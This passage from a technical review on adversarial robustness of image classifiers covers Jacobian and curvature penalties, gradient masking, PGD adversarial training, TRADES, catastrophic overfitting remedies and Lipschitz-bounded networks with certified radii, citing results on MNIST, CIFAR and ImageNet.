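where CE is the cross-entropy and ∇ₓCE is the list of its slopes with respect to the input features. An ordinary training step makes one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute its slopes with respect to the weights. Double backpropagation first runs backward to the input to get ∇ₓCE. It then differentiates that whole calculation with respect to the weights, to find out how to make ∇ₓCE smaller. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count five passes per batch in total, compared with two for ordinary training.

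Ross and Doshi-Velez tested small networks on handwritten digits, house numbers and letters in different fonts. They chose penalty strengths that kept the networks at least 97% as accurate as before on unaltered images. The penalised networks resisted adversarial examples made for other networks, and generally did better than networks trained on single-step attacks when the changes were large. But they still seemed vulnerable to attacks that used the penalised networks' own gradients. Many of the successful attacks on them made a digit look more like the attacker's chosen digit to a person as well.

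One weakness of this penalty is that it acts on the loss, which is already flat wherever the model is confident and right. Varga and colleagues show that

∇ₓCE = (p − y)ᵀJ,

where p is the list of predicted probabilities, y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and J is the input Jacobian of the logits. As the predictions approach the labels, p − y goes to zero and takes the penalty with it, however steep the logits are. In the classifier with w = 200, the loss is almost flat at a correctly classified point 0.1 from the midpoint, while the slope of the logit is still 200. A penalty on the Jacobian of the probabilities fades for the same reason.

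### The Jacobian penalty

Hoffman and colleagues instead penalise the Jacobian of the logits, which doesn't fade in this way:

loss = CE + (α/2) × ‖J‖²,

where ‖J‖ is the Frobenius norm, averaged in its squared form over the batch. Computing it exactly takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 for ImageNet. They estimate it with a single random projection:

1. For each image, draw a random number from a normal distribution for each of the C classes, and rescale the list to a length of 1. Call the result v.
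2. Multiply each logit by its entry in v and add up the products, which gives a single number.
3. Run one backward pass to find the slope of that number with respect to every input feature. The result is vJ.
4. Square the length of vJ and multiply it by C.
5. Average over the batch, and differentiate the result with respect to the weights.

The estimate is right on average because each entry of v has an average square of 1/C and the products of different entries average to zero. For a single image, its variance can be as large as 2(C − 1)/(C + 2) times the square of the true value, which for ten classes means a typical error of up to about 120%. Averaging over a batch of 100 similar images reduces this to about 12%. On MNIST, networks trained with one projection had nearly the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as networks trained with the exact calculation. Training took about 1.3 times as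 long as usual on MNIST and up to twice as long on CIFAR-10.

The penalty cut the Jacobian norm from 33 to 1.1 on MNIST, where clean accuracy stayed at about 99%. On CIFAR-10 the norm fell from 115 to 4 and clean accuracy from 76.8% to 75.4%. Lower norms alone don't show robustness, because a higher temperature would reduce them too. The distance to the nearest adversarial example that an attack could find is more informative, and Hoffman and colleagues could typically double it without losing much clean accuracy. The penalised MNIST network also resisted PGD attacks better than an adversarially trained one, but that network had trained on single-step changes of at most 0.01 per pixel, while the PGD test allowed 0.125.

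A newer variant penalises the effect of the most influential pixel value instead of the total effect. Each column of the Jacobian lists how one pixel value affects all the logits. In *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025) penalise the squared length of the longest column. They use random vectors of 1s and −1s to estimate every column's length, pick the column that seems longest, and compute its length exactly. Updating the penalty only once every few steps makes the extra training time negligible.

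On CIFAR-100, their penalty raised accuracy under a two-step PGD attack from 11.7% to 14.5%, while the Frobenius penalty raised it to 13.3%. On TinyImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes, their penalty raised accuracy from 20.2% to 23.4%. A two-step attack is very weak, and a longer one would probably lower all of these figures. Without a penalty, the CIFAR-100 network's accuracy was 24.4% under the single-step fast gradient sign method and about half that under two-step PGD.

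### Higher accuracy from small training sets

Penalising the slope can raise clean accuracy when training data are scarce. Varga and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of standard datasets, with a slope penalty almost identical to that of Hoffman and colleagues. The table shows average clean accuracy over ten runs.

| Training images | No Jacobian penalty | Jacobian penalty |
|---|---|---|
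| MNIST, 200 per class | 97.4% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 200 per class | 55.6% | 59.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 200 per class | 49.6% | 52.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 500 per class | 44.6% | 50.8% |

The networks in the first three rows also used weight decay, so the Jacobian penalty provides a benefit beyond that of weight decay. The gain is clearest on TinyImageNet, where repeated runs varied by only about 0.6 points, compared with up to 3 points on the two CIFAR datasets. Double backpropagation did slightly better than the Jacobian penalty on MNIST but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 48.7%, probably because a penalty that fades during training is hard to tune.

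Hoffman and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10. With 30 images per class, the penalty raised accuracy from 26.6% to 30.0%, but with the full training set it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. With few examples, the model has to fill wide gaps between them, and gentle slopes are a reasonable assumption there. In a one-dimensional test that supports this explanation, Varga and colleagues fitted a curve to 100 noisy points from a sine wave. Penalising the slope only at those points made the whole curve smoother.

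The gains may be smaller in ordinary use because Varga and colleagues left out data augmentation, the standard practice of adding shifted, flipped or recoloured copies of the images. Like the penalties, augmentation helps most when data are scarce. Too strong a penalty also harms accuracy, which collapsed on the small MNIST sets once the strength of double backpropagation passed a threshold.

### Curvature and local linearity

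A gentle slope at a training point gives little protection if the surface steepens just beyond it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, make this exact for two classes, assuming that the loss near an input is quadratic. Let c be the rise in the loss needed to change the label, g the length of the loss gradient, and κ the largest curvature in any direction. The l2 distance to the nearest adversarial example is then at least

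(g/κ) × (√(1 + 2κc/g²) − 1).

With c = 1 and g = 1, this guaranteed distance is 0.73 when κ = 1 and 0.13 when κ = 100. When the curvature is high, flattening the surface at the point increases it only slightly. If training removes the slope completely but leaves κ at 100, the distance rises from 0.13 to 0.14.

Their method, CURE, therefore penalises the change in the gradient between the input and a point a short distance h away:

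loss = CE + α × ‖∇ₓCE(x + hz) − ∇ₓCE(x)‖² / h²,

where z is a direction in which the curvature is likely to be high. The step h has to be a real distance, because the logits of a ReLU network have no curvature at all within a linear piece. Each direction takes one extra backward pass, before the passes that update the weights.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with CURE had 81.2% accuracy on clean images and 36.3% under a 20-step PGD attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Adversarial training gave 79.4% and 43.7%, and ordinary training gave 94.9% and 0%. With a larger network, CURE reached 83.1% and 41.4%, and adversarial training reached 87.3% and 45.8%. The experiments predate the stronger AutoAttack, so true robust accuracy may be lower for both methods.

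A related penalty uses the loss at two random points near the input and at a third point on the line between them:

[t × CE(x₁) + (1 − t) × CE(x₂) − CE(t × x₁ + (1 − t) × x₂)]²,

where t is a random number between 0 and 1. This local linearity error is zero if the loss changes at a constant rate between the points. It needs only values of the loss, with no gradient with respect to the input. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, penalise how far the logits move when the input changes by a real distance, either at random or in the worst direction a search finds. They add this to adversarial training to help a model cope with new types of attack. *Compositional Curvature Bounds* takes a global approach: *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes a penalty on an upper bound for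 the curvature of the whole network, which covers all inputs instead of only those near the training data.

Curvature penalties take about four times as much computation as ordinary training, according to Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*. They argue that a large learning rate can also lower the curvature, with almost no extra computation, because gradient descent with large steps cannot settle where the loss curves sharply with respect to the weights. Under certain assumptions, they prove that this effect carries over to curvature with respect to the input. Their experiments test whether explanations of a prediction stay stable under attack, but not whether the predicted class does.

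### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients no longer help an attacker find adversarial examples that still exist. A penalty on slope or curvature at the training points can cause it. Suppose the probability of the correct class is 0.99 everywhere within 0.01 of a training point but falls to 0.01 at a distance of 0.02. The slope and curvature at the point are zero, so the penalty there is zero too, and an attack that starts from the point has no direction to follow. The model could then pass a weak robustness test even though the spike is unchanged.

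Defensive distillation trains a network at a high temperature on another network's probabilities, then uses it at the normal temperature. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that on two of their three image datasets, the distilled network's gradients were so small that a single-step attack usually returned the images unchanged. But adversarial examples made for other networks fooled it easily. Hoffman and colleagues similarly found that a network distilled at a temperature of 100 seemed robust when they attacked it at a temperature of 1, but not when they attacked it at 100.

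If a model isn't masking its gradients, attacks borrowed from another model, or attacks that use no gradients, should not beat a strong gradient attack on the model itself. Accuracy should also stop falling once an attack has run for long enough, and it should reach zero when the permitted change is very large. The gradient-penalised networks of Ross and Doshi-Velez showed no masking on the first test, because attacks using their own gradients worked better than borrowed ones. Their resistance to borrowed attacks is therefore a poor measure of how far their boundaries are from the images.

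### Gradient penalties on ImageNet

For years, gradient penalties were much less effective than adversarial training on large image collections. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues closed most of the gap with a simple penalty:

loss = 0.8 × CE + 1.2 × (ε/σ) × ‖∇ₓCE‖₁,

where ‖∇ₓCE‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes, ε is 4/255, and σ = 0.225 adjusts for the scaling of the network's inputs. The worst-case rise in the loss under a linear prediction is ε times this sum, so the penalty approximates adversarial training without running an attack. They trained a Swin transformer, a modern image network, starting from pretrained weights. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for three sizes of change per pixel value.

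| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Passes per batch | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2 | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 5 | 1.85 |
| Adversarial, 3-step PGD | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 8 | 2.94 |

Masking is unlikely to explain the result. Doubling the number of steps in most of AutoAttack's component attacks changed the success rate by only 0.02 percentage points. Adversarial examples generated against the adversarially trained network left the penalised network with 63.6% accuracy, compared with 54% under a 100-step PGD attack on the penalised network itself. A slightly stronger penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy by about another 1.5 points.

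The activation function, the non-linear step inside each unit, seems to have held back earlier attempts. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50 with GeLU or SiLU, which have a similar shape but a smooth bend instead of a sharp corner. With the gradient penalty, the ReLU version reached only 16.9% clean and 6.8% robust accuracy, while the GeLU version reached 60.3% and 30.0%, and the SiLU version 61.8% and 30.6%. Adversarial training was much less sensitive to the activation function, with robust accuracy between 31.6% and 33.4% for all three.

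A ReLU network's slope jumps between its linear pieces, so gradients are an unreliable guide to reducing that slope. Training also failed with smooth activations if the learning rate started too high or the optimiser did not adapt its step size to each weight.

A penalty that changed the direction of the gradient, with no term for its size, also improved robustness. In adversarially trained networks, the gradient is largest along the edges of objects in the image. The penalty trained the gradients of the logits to follow those edges, and the resulting network had 76.8% clean and 35.0% robust accuracy.

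The remaining gap to adversarial training seems to come from the surface away from the training points. At the images themselves, the penalised and adversarially trained networks had the same average gradient length, 0.31, and almost the same curvature. But along the path from an image to its attacked version, the penalised network's curvature rose well above the adversarially trained network's, and its slope and loss rose faster. Its average local linearity error within 4/255 of the images was also more than twice as large.

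The effect of moving the penalty to points near the images depended on how Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues chose those points. Applying it at images with random noise raised robust accuracy by only 0.4 points, to 52.0%. When they started from the adversarially trained network and applied the penalty at attacked images for one epoch, robust accuracy reached 56.5%, slightly above the 56.1% from adversarial training alone.

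## Training on worst-case inputs

A slope penalty limits steepness at the training points, but the surface can still steepen a short distance away. Adversarial training directly lowers the loss in the surrounding region. For each training example, it searches for the change, up to a set size, that raises the loss the most. The model then trains on the changed example with its original label.

### One training step

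Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss L over the training examples (x, y). Adversarial training puts a maximum inside the average, which makes it a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, solved this one approximately for neural networks by running PGD inside the training loop. With an l-infinity limit, one training step works as follows:

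1. Start from a random point x′ within ε of the training image x in every pixel value.
2. Run a set number of PGD steps. Each one moves every pixel value by a fixed amount in whichever direction raises the loss, but never further than ε from its original value.
3. Compute the loss at the final x′ and update the weights by gradient descent, as if x′ were an ordinary training image.

For CIFAR-10, "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" used seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), each of size 2/255, and limited the total change in each pixel value to 8/255. Each PGD step takes a forward and a backward pass, and so does the weight update, so a batch takes 16 passes instead of the usual 2.

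The weight update treats x′ as fixed, although the worst change depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the search has found the true maximum, since a small change in the weights then alters the maximum loss at the same rate as it alters the loss at x′. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because ReLU units put corners in the loss and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. In practice, the loss on attacked training images still fell steadily.

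Mądry and colleagues checked the search by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were very similar, with no outliers. One short search therefore probably gets close to the highest loss that a gradient-based search can find, though it could still miss a tiny isolated peak.

The resulting CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step attack. The same design reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. The results of adversarial training depended heavily on network size. The smallest networks learned to classify well with ordinary training, but with adversarial training they predicted the same class for every input.

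### The linear case

For a linear classifier, the worst change has an exact formula. Take a score z = w·x + b and labels y = 1 and y = −1. The signed score yz is positive when the classifier is right, and the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−yz)). A change δ shifts the signed score by

y × (w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ).

If no δᵢ can exceed ε in size, an attacker does the most damage by setting each δᵢ to −ε × y × sign(wᵢ). Every term in the sum then contributes −ε|wᵢ|, so the signed score falls by ε‖w‖₁, where the l1 norm ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training therefore minimises the average of

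ln(1 + e^(−yz + ε‖w‖₁)).

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this formula, and *Robust Classification* (Bertsimas, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) proves the equivalent for other norms. For l2 changes, the signed score falls by ε times the l2 length of the weights.

Large weights raise this loss, so robust training is a form of regularisation. It differs from adding a fixed penalty α‖w‖₁ because the norm is inside the logarithm. As ‖w‖₁ grows, the fixed penalty rises at a constant rate α, while an example's robust loss rises at a rate of ε times the probability that the model assigns to the wrong class after the attack. At ε = 0.1, the robust loss rises at a rate of 0.05 when that probability is one half and 0.001 when it is 1%.

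Weight decay and robust training give different curves for the separated borrowers, where defaulters are at x = 1 and everyone else is at x = −1. Weight decay stopped the slope at w = 3.4. With robust training at ε = 0.1 and the midpoint at 0, the worst signed score is 0.9w, so the loss keeps falling as w grows and the curve steepens without limit. Robust training instead controls where the jump is. If the midpoint were at 0.95, an attack could push defaulters across it, and a steeper curve would increase the loss. The final curve is nearly vertical at the midpoint, but the jump is far from every borrower, so there is no spike within 0.1 of the data. At ε = 1.2, an attack can move anyone past the midpoint, and the best weight is zero.

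Robust training also discards faint patterns. In the earlier example, cat and dog photographs differ from mid-gray by an average of 0.01 per pixel value, in opposite directions. If all 3,072 weights equal a, this pattern adds 30.7a to the average signed score. An attack with ε = 0.02 subtracts 61.4a, so the best choice is a = 0.

Bertsimas and colleagues show that when ε‖w‖ is small, the robust loss is roughly the ordinary loss plus ε‖w‖ times the summed probabilities of the wrong class. The added term behaves like a fixed regularisation penalty as long as those probabilities stay about the same. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness*, find that adversarial training of linear models with surplus parameters includes the standard l1 and l2 penalties as special cases.

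A fixed penalty can be much too strong in a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues got good results on MNIST from adversarial training with ε = 0.25. When they instead put an l1 penalty on the first layer, even a coefficient of 0.0025 left the network stuck with more than 5% error on its training set.

### The link to the Jacobian

For a deep network, a norm of the input Jacobian J takes the place of ‖w‖₁. The (p, q) operator norm of J is the largest lq size of Jv over all input directions v whose lp size is 1. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, prove that adversarial training is equivalent to penalising this norm at each training example, under four conditions:

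- The network is piecewise linear, and all permitted changes to the example stay within one linear piece.
- The attack maximises the lq distance between the logits before and after the change, and training adds this distance to the ordinary loss.
- The attack's step size goes to infinity, so each step lands on the edge of the permitted region and only the latest gradient matters.
- Both p and q are 1, 2 or infinity.

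Within one linear piece, a change δ moves the logits by exactly Jδ, so the largest movement from a change of size at most ε is ε times the operator norm of J. With a single logit and l-infinity changes, this is again ε‖w‖₁.

According to the theorem, the attack finds that movement by multiplying the current change by J and then by J's transpose at each step. The power method finds a matrix's leading singular direction the same way. If J has singular values of 3 and 1, each step makes the leading direction nine times stronger relative to the other. Roth and colleagues conclude that one step is usually too few, so neither single-step training nor gradient penalties should protect against longer attacks. But in Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' ImageNet results, a gradient penalty came close to adversarial training, which suggests that this conclusion is too strong.

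Standard adversarial training doesn't meet the conditions for this equivalence. Its cross-entropy loss pushes the logits in the direction of the predicted probabilities minus the label, which need not be the direction in which they move furthest. The permitted input changes also cross many linear pieces. Roth and colleagues argue that the equivalence holds approximately as long as the Jacobian stays nearly constant, and they measured much smaller departures from linearity after adversarial training. But they measured absolute departures, which shrink along with the slope, and Szymkowiak and colleagues found that the linear range remained shorter than the changes used in training.

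The experiments support the link better than one would expect from its conditions. Roth and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with a penalty on the largest singular value of J at the training images, and tuned the penalty so that clean accuracy matched that of adversarially trained networks. Both kinds of network were equally robust to 10-step attacks. A penalty on each layer's norm, which limits the slope everywhere, barely improved robustness.

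The iteration can also converge to the wrong direction. Tsyganov and colleagues give the example of a 2 × 2 diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. Its (2, ∞) norm is 2, but from a random start the iteration returns 1 with probability at least 0.295, however long it runs. An attack that settles on the wrong direction leaves the steepest one unpenalised, at least until the next random start.

### TRADES

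Adversarial training in its basic form uses only attacked images. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide robust error into two parts. Natural error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of a decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each:

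loss = CE(p(x), y) + β × max over x′ of KL(p(x), p(x′)),

where p(x) is the list of predicted probabilities at x, and x′ is any input within ε of it. The KL divergence measures how far apart two lists of probabilities are. Zhang and colleagues allow other loss functions in the second term; *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives the KL version.

Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 at x and 0.6 at the worst x′. The cross-entropy is 0.11 and the KL divergence is 0.23. At β = 6, the KL term contributes 1.36 to the loss, so training mostly reduces the gap between the two predictions. The KL term doesn't depend on the label and is zero for a model with the same output everywhere, so only the cross-entropy term rewards correct predictions.

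TRADES searches for x′ by gradient ascent on the KL divergence. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at x, so TRADES adds a little random noise to x before the first step.

Raising β makes the network more robust and less accurate on clean images. Zhang and colleagues measured this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using a 20-step attack with a limit of 0.031:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
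|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The trade-off between robust and clean accuracy gets worse as β rises. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4, while raising it from 1 to 5 increases robust accuracy by 6 points and lowers clean accuracy by 5. On MNIST, with input changes of up to 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

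With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 84.9% clean and 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Its natural error was therefore about 15% and its boundary error at least 28%. Extending the attack to 1,000 steps lowered robust accuracy by 0.2 points. TRADES also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions, where attackers needed changes 11% larger on average to fool it than to fool the runner-up. These results made it a standard baseline, but they predate AutoAttack and no longer reflect the best available accuracy.

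### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training replaces the seven small steps with one fast gradient sign method step of size ε, which cuts the passes per batch from 16 to 4. However, it can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under multi-step attacks collapses to nearly zero within about an epoch, partway through training, while accuracy under the single-step attack rises. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes this as overfitting to the weak attack used in training and reports that it also happens with a one-step version of DeepFool.

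A one-dimensional example shows how a model can resist a large step and fail against a smaller one. Suppose the margin of an image, t gray levels along the attack direction, is

M(t) = −2 + (5/16)(t − 4)².

The margin is 3 at the image, −2 at t = 4, and 3 again at t = 8. It falls by 2.5 per gray level at the image, so the gradient correctly points toward lower margins. But a single step of 8 jumps over the valley and lands where the model is right. PGD with steps of 2 finds an error on its first step, where the margin is −0.75. Single-step training never measures the loss in the valley, so it doesn't train the model to correct its errors there.

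Real networks develop valleys of this kind. In *SORA* (2026), Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues took a collapsed network, trained with a limit of 8/255, and tested it on single steps of different sizes. Accuracy dropped sharply for steps of 2/255 but stayed high for steps of 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network has learned to handle particular step sizes. The training method was meant to remove spikes, but it created one between the training image and the changed image.

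Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the collapse almost batch by batch in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Within 100 batches, accuracy under a 10-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Images with the smallest margins tended to fail first. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and a longer attack fell from 0.82 to zero. By then the training attack did almost nothing, so the network was effectively training on clean images. Accuracy under a three-step attack with small steps was 86% and rising, so a quick check of that kind would have missed the collapse.

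Pan also explains why training doesn't undo the damage. Pan kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout the collapse, and tested networks along the straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% along the line, but when the two sets of weights were compared after the collapse, robust accuracy lost 69% to 77% of its value. Because the loss is so flat, gradient descent barely pushes the weights back.

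This account doesn't explain what starts the drift. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, triggered a collapse by giving the images extra features that help classification but aren't enough for robustness. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) found that training on images with large input gradients led to collapse, while training on images with small ones did not. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the attack to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that a network has learned to associate with a label. A single-step attack uses the correct label to compute its change, so the change can carry information about that label. This would explain why networks are sometimes more accurate on attacked images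 than on clean ones.

### Keeping single-step training stable

The simplest way to keep single-step adversarial training from collapsing is to use more attack steps. *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that single-step training on CIFAR-10 collapsed after 19 epochs and that stronger, multi-step examples prevented this. However, the extra steps add back most of the computation that single-step training avoids.

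Teymourian and colleagues list several remedies that need less computation. Wong and colleagues started the single step from a random point, and de Jorge and colleagues later used larger random changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty that keeps gradients aligned across the permitted region, and Rocamora and colleagues penalised departures from local linearity. Many of these methods need separate tuning for each dataset and network, which offsets some of the time they save.

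SORA instead varies the step size. In the valley example, a random step between 0 and 8 gray levels lands on a misclassified point about 63% of the time, so the valley would soon raise the training loss. To set the range, SORA compares the gradient used for the attack with the gradient at the attacked image, which training can obtain with almost no extra computation while updating the weights. SORA can safely take larger steps when the two gradients agree, because the surface is then fairly straight, and it shortens the steps when they disagree. In one run of ordinary single-step training, this agreement began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under single-step and longer attacks visibly diverged.

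After each epoch, Pan measures accuracy under a 10-step attack on held-out images and, if it has dropped too far below its best value, resets the weights to their running average. The underlying training method also penalises differences between the logits of clean and attacked images. Half of its CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, but none did with them. The networks reached 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 27.2% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 result is slightly better than that of the multi-step method used for comparison and took about half the computation. Resets don't fix plain single-step training, because its weights keep drifting in one direction and the average eventually drifts with them.

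### Robust overfitting and generated images

Multi-step training has a slower failure called robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks and then declines as training continues. The training objective covers only the regions around the training images, so a network can keep lowering the worst-case loss there by fitting details, including wrong labels, that don't carry over to new images.

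*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) attributes the decline to the loss of features that several classes share, such as wheels, which are evidence for both cars and trucks. In this account, a network learns shared features early and later drops them for features specific to one class. The paper reports that shared features also nearly vanish in catastrophic overfitting, so the two failures may have a common cause. However, the correlation between lost features and lost robustness doesn't show which causes the other.

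Early stopping limits the damage, but it has to be based on robust accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed in 2014 that error on clean validation images had levelled off while error on attacked ones was still changing, so they used the attacked images to decide when to stop. Methods in the benchmark that Pan used similarly keep the weights with the best accuracy under a 10-step attack.

Adding training images addresses the cause more directly. The second term of TRADES needs no labels, so it can use unlabelled images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* combines this with self-training, in which a model trained in the ordinary way labels the extra images.

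Developers can also generate the extra images with a separate model. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 now uses tens to hundreds of millions of synthetic images. The largest pipeline it cites has 300 million unique images, 6,000 times the original training set, and uses 500 million training samples in total. The network therefore uses each image fewer than two times on average and has little opportunity to overfit any one of them. This pipeline requires more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, although the photographs are only 32 by 32 pixels.

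That drawback is a reason to look for ways to make networks robust without attacking them during training. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* builds a network from coupled oscillators, which are units that pull their neighbours toward a consistent state. It pretrains the network to predict one altered view of an image from another. The network reached 76.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but its clean accuracy was lower than that of large adversarially trained networks. Without the pretraining, it reached 65.0% robust accuracy, and an ordinary ResNet with the same pretraining had almost no robustness.

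These figures need more caution than those for a standard network. The oscillators start in random states, so the attack must average gradients over repeated runs, and its results aren't directly comparable with ordinary AutoAttack scores. Randomness can also mask gradients. The paper checks for this with gradient-free attacks and attacks generated on another network, but an attack designed for oscillators might still succeed more often. The effect is also fragile, since increasing the oscillators' dimension from two to four sharply reduced robust accuracy.

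### Other changes and the lack of a guarantee

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. Training with an l-infinity limit of 8/255, for example, leaves out the single discoloured dot described earlier, although the limit allows changes with more than three times the dot's l2 length. Rotating or shifting an image usually exceeds the limit too.

Accuracy can also drop sharply when changes are slightly larger than those used in training, as happened with an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained on changes of up to 0.3 per pixel value. The smoothing is also limited to certain inputs. Roth and colleagues found that adversarial training enlarged the linear pieces around test images but had no effect on those around images of random noise.

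Training with PGD doesn't guarantee robustness even to permitted changes, because PGD finds only a lower bound on the maximum loss around each training image. Solving the min-max problem would give a guarantee if training could find the true maximum around every input and make it small. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was 50.0% accurate under a seven-step attack like the one used in its training, but 45.8% under 20 steps. They conjectured that a network resistant to PGD would resist every gradient-based attack, yet AutoAttack later lowered the reported robust accuracy of almost every defence that Croce and Hein tested. Proving that no permitted change alters a prediction requires a bound on the surface throughout the region, which a search like PGD can't provide.

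## Models with a guaranteed limit on slope

A solver can prove that a prediction is robust by accounting for every permitted change to the input. But Brau and colleagues point out that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so exact solvers are too slow for networks of useful size. Two other methods work for much larger networks. Developers can build a network whose Lipschitz constant they know in advance, or average an existing classifier's predictions over random noise.

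### From a slope limit to a certified radius

Suppose the logits have an l2 Lipschitz constant of L, and the highest logit is M above the next highest. A change to the input of length r then moves the list of logits by at most L × r. The predicted class can change only if the top logit and a rival become equal. The shortest way to close a gap of M is to lower one logit by M/2 and raise the other by M/2. That move has a length of √((M/2)² + (M/2)²), or M/√2. Dividing this by L gives the formula used earlier:

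certified radius = M / (√2 × L).

Once L is known, computing this radius takes a single pass through the network. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses a general formula in which √2 becomes 2 if L measures changes to both the input and the logits in the l-infinity norm.

With a slope limit of L = 1, a margin of 0.34 guarantees a radius of 0.24. Ordinary networks get much smaller guarantees because their slope limit, the product of their layers' norms, is much higher. For 20 layers with a norm of 1.5 each, a margin of 10 guarantees a radius of about 0.002.

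A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a model is confidently wrong about an image, a large certified radius means only that it is also wrong about nearby images. Researchers therefore report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and with a certified radius of at least a stated size. True robust accuracy is at least this figure, because a certificate can only understate robustness, and at most the accuracy under attack.

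### Keeping every layer at a slope of 1

A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so if every layer has a constant of at most 1, the whole network does too. A linear layer's constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the most it can stretch any change. Dividing the matrix by that value brings the constant down to 1 but also shrinks the other singular values, so 3 and 1 become 1 and 1/3. If ten such layers have their singular directions aligned, a change in the second direction shrinks by a factor of about 59,000. The network is then far flatter than its limit allows, so its margins and certified radii are needlessly small.

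Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they only rotate or reflect their input. All their singular values are 1, so they preserve the length of any change in that input. Brau and colleagues group methods for keeping weights orthogonal by whether they act on the loss, the weights or the training step.

Cisse and colleagues took the first route in Parseval networks, which add a penalty for each weight matrix W:

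(β/2) × ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where I is the identity matrix and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. The penalty is zero only when W is orthogonal. With β and the learning rate both at one half, a gradient step on the penalty alone turns each singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999 over four steps. In practice, training can afford only a few such steps per weight update, and the classification loss keeps pulling the weights away again. The matrices end up nearly orthogonal, which doesn't guarantee a strict limit.

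Parameterisation makes the limit exact by computing W from free parameters θ with a formula that always gives a permitted matrix. One such formula is

W = exp(θ − θᵀ),

where exp is the matrix exponential. For a 2 × 2 matrix, θ − θᵀ has zeros on its diagonal and a and −a elsewhere, and W is a rotation by the angle a. Gradient descent can choose any a and the layer still preserves lengths. The drawback is that training has to evaluate and differentiate the formula in every layer at every step.

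Guaranteeing a limit on slope takes more computation for convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image. Some methods use a Fourier transform to turn the convolution into a separate small matrix for each frequency, then make each matrix orthogonal. These methods must compute the transform and its inverse in every convolutional layer, even after training.

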